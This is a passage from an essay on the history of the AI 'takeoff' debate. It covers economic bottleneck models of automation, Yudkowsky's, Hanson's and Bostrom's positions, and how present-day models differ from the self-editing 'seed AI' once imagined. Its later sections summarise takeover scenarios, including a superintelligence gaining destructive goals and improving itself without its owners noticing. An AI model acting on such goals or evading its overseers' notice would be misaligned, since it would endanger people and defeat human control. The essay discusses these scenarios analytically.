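The table assumes that workers stay at their old tasks. In that case, even when machines do 99 percent of the tasks, the remaining 1 percent removes more than 90 percent of the possible gain. The bottleneck is much weaker if workers can switch tasks. If they were spread evenly over the tasks at first, and all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and worked just as well there, output would rise by factors of about 4, 92 and 917 in the first three rows.

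More had argued at the symposium that slower people would hold a superintelligence back in much the same way. The three economists based the main parts of their model on other work: Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation, and William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that services such as live music become relatively expensive because musicians can't play much faster than they used to.

They don't simply support More either. In the bottom row of the table, no bottleneck remains, and Aghion and his co-authors describe conditions under which growth then accelerates without limit. If machines also do all the research, output can reach infinity in finite time, as in Moravec's equations. More assumed that people would keep doing some of the work for a long time, and the model shows how much depends on that assumption, but not whether it is true.

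In 2026, Tadepalli applied similar reasoning to AI research, as did Cunningham and his colleagues. They tried to measure whether Yudkowsky's feedback or More's bottleneck is stronger, using models that include both.

### What had changed since 1998

Hardly anyone in 1998 pictured the kind of AI that companies build today. Yudkowsky listed neural networks among his five breakthroughs, but his seed AI was a program written by people that could then read and edit its own code. Even in 2008, he and Hanson compared only two routes in detail, writing AI by hand and copying human brains. Hanson thought brain copying would probably come first.

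A reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out this difficulty at the time, writing that the working code of a real AI would probably be small and already well optimised, while the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned connections. Such an AI, the reader argued, could improve its basic algorithm only a little and might be unable to understand the rest. Today's models fit that description well. They can help to train a better successor, as the reader allowed that an AI might, but training a large model takes months. The "codic cortex", which would let a program see its own faults at a glance, would have little code to examine.

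Spending has also become central to the debate. In 1998 most of the argument about computing was about how fast chips would improve, and Yudkowsky soon began to worry that people would stop buying faster ones. In Davidson's model, spending is one of the main causes of progress, because a developer can get more computing power by buying more chips as well as by waiting for better ones. A takeoff that needs ever larger purchases is easier for outsiders to see, and it can stall if investors lose confidence.

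The two sides never divided neatly by profession, although people sometimes describe the later debate as one between AI researchers, who expect a jump, and economists, who don't. More, a philosopher, and Benford, a physicist, both doubted a sudden jump, as did Sandberg and Chislenko, who were not economists either. Christiano, who defended the gradual view in 2018, is an AI researcher.

### The participants since then

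Yudkowsky has changed his mind about the outcome far more than about the possibility of a rapid rise. In 1998 he welcomed the singularity. By 2013 he thought that whether a hard takeoff was good or bad depended entirely on the AI's goals. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international halt. The book's warning depends less on a sudden jump than his earlier forecasts did. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that he had already suggested a local takeoff might not need recursive self-improvement.

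Hanson developed his alternative in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of uploads that doubles every month or so. The book grew out of his 1994 article on uploads and his history of growth modes. When language models revived the fear of a sudden takeover, he argued in *AI Risk, Again* (2023) that the scenario combines several unusual assumptions. One system would have to improve itself far faster than its rivals could, across a very wide range of tasks, without its owners noticing in time, and acquire destructive goals while doing so. He had made the first of these objections to Yudkowsky a quarter of a century earlier.

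Bostrom has moved from describing takeoffs to asking how people should time one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive, who will otherwise die of age or disease and might live far longer with a superintelligence's help. On that basis, he finds that even a substantial risk of catastrophe can be worth taking. For many of the parameter values he tried, it is best to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. In Vinge's story of the arms race, neither side dares to stop at that point.
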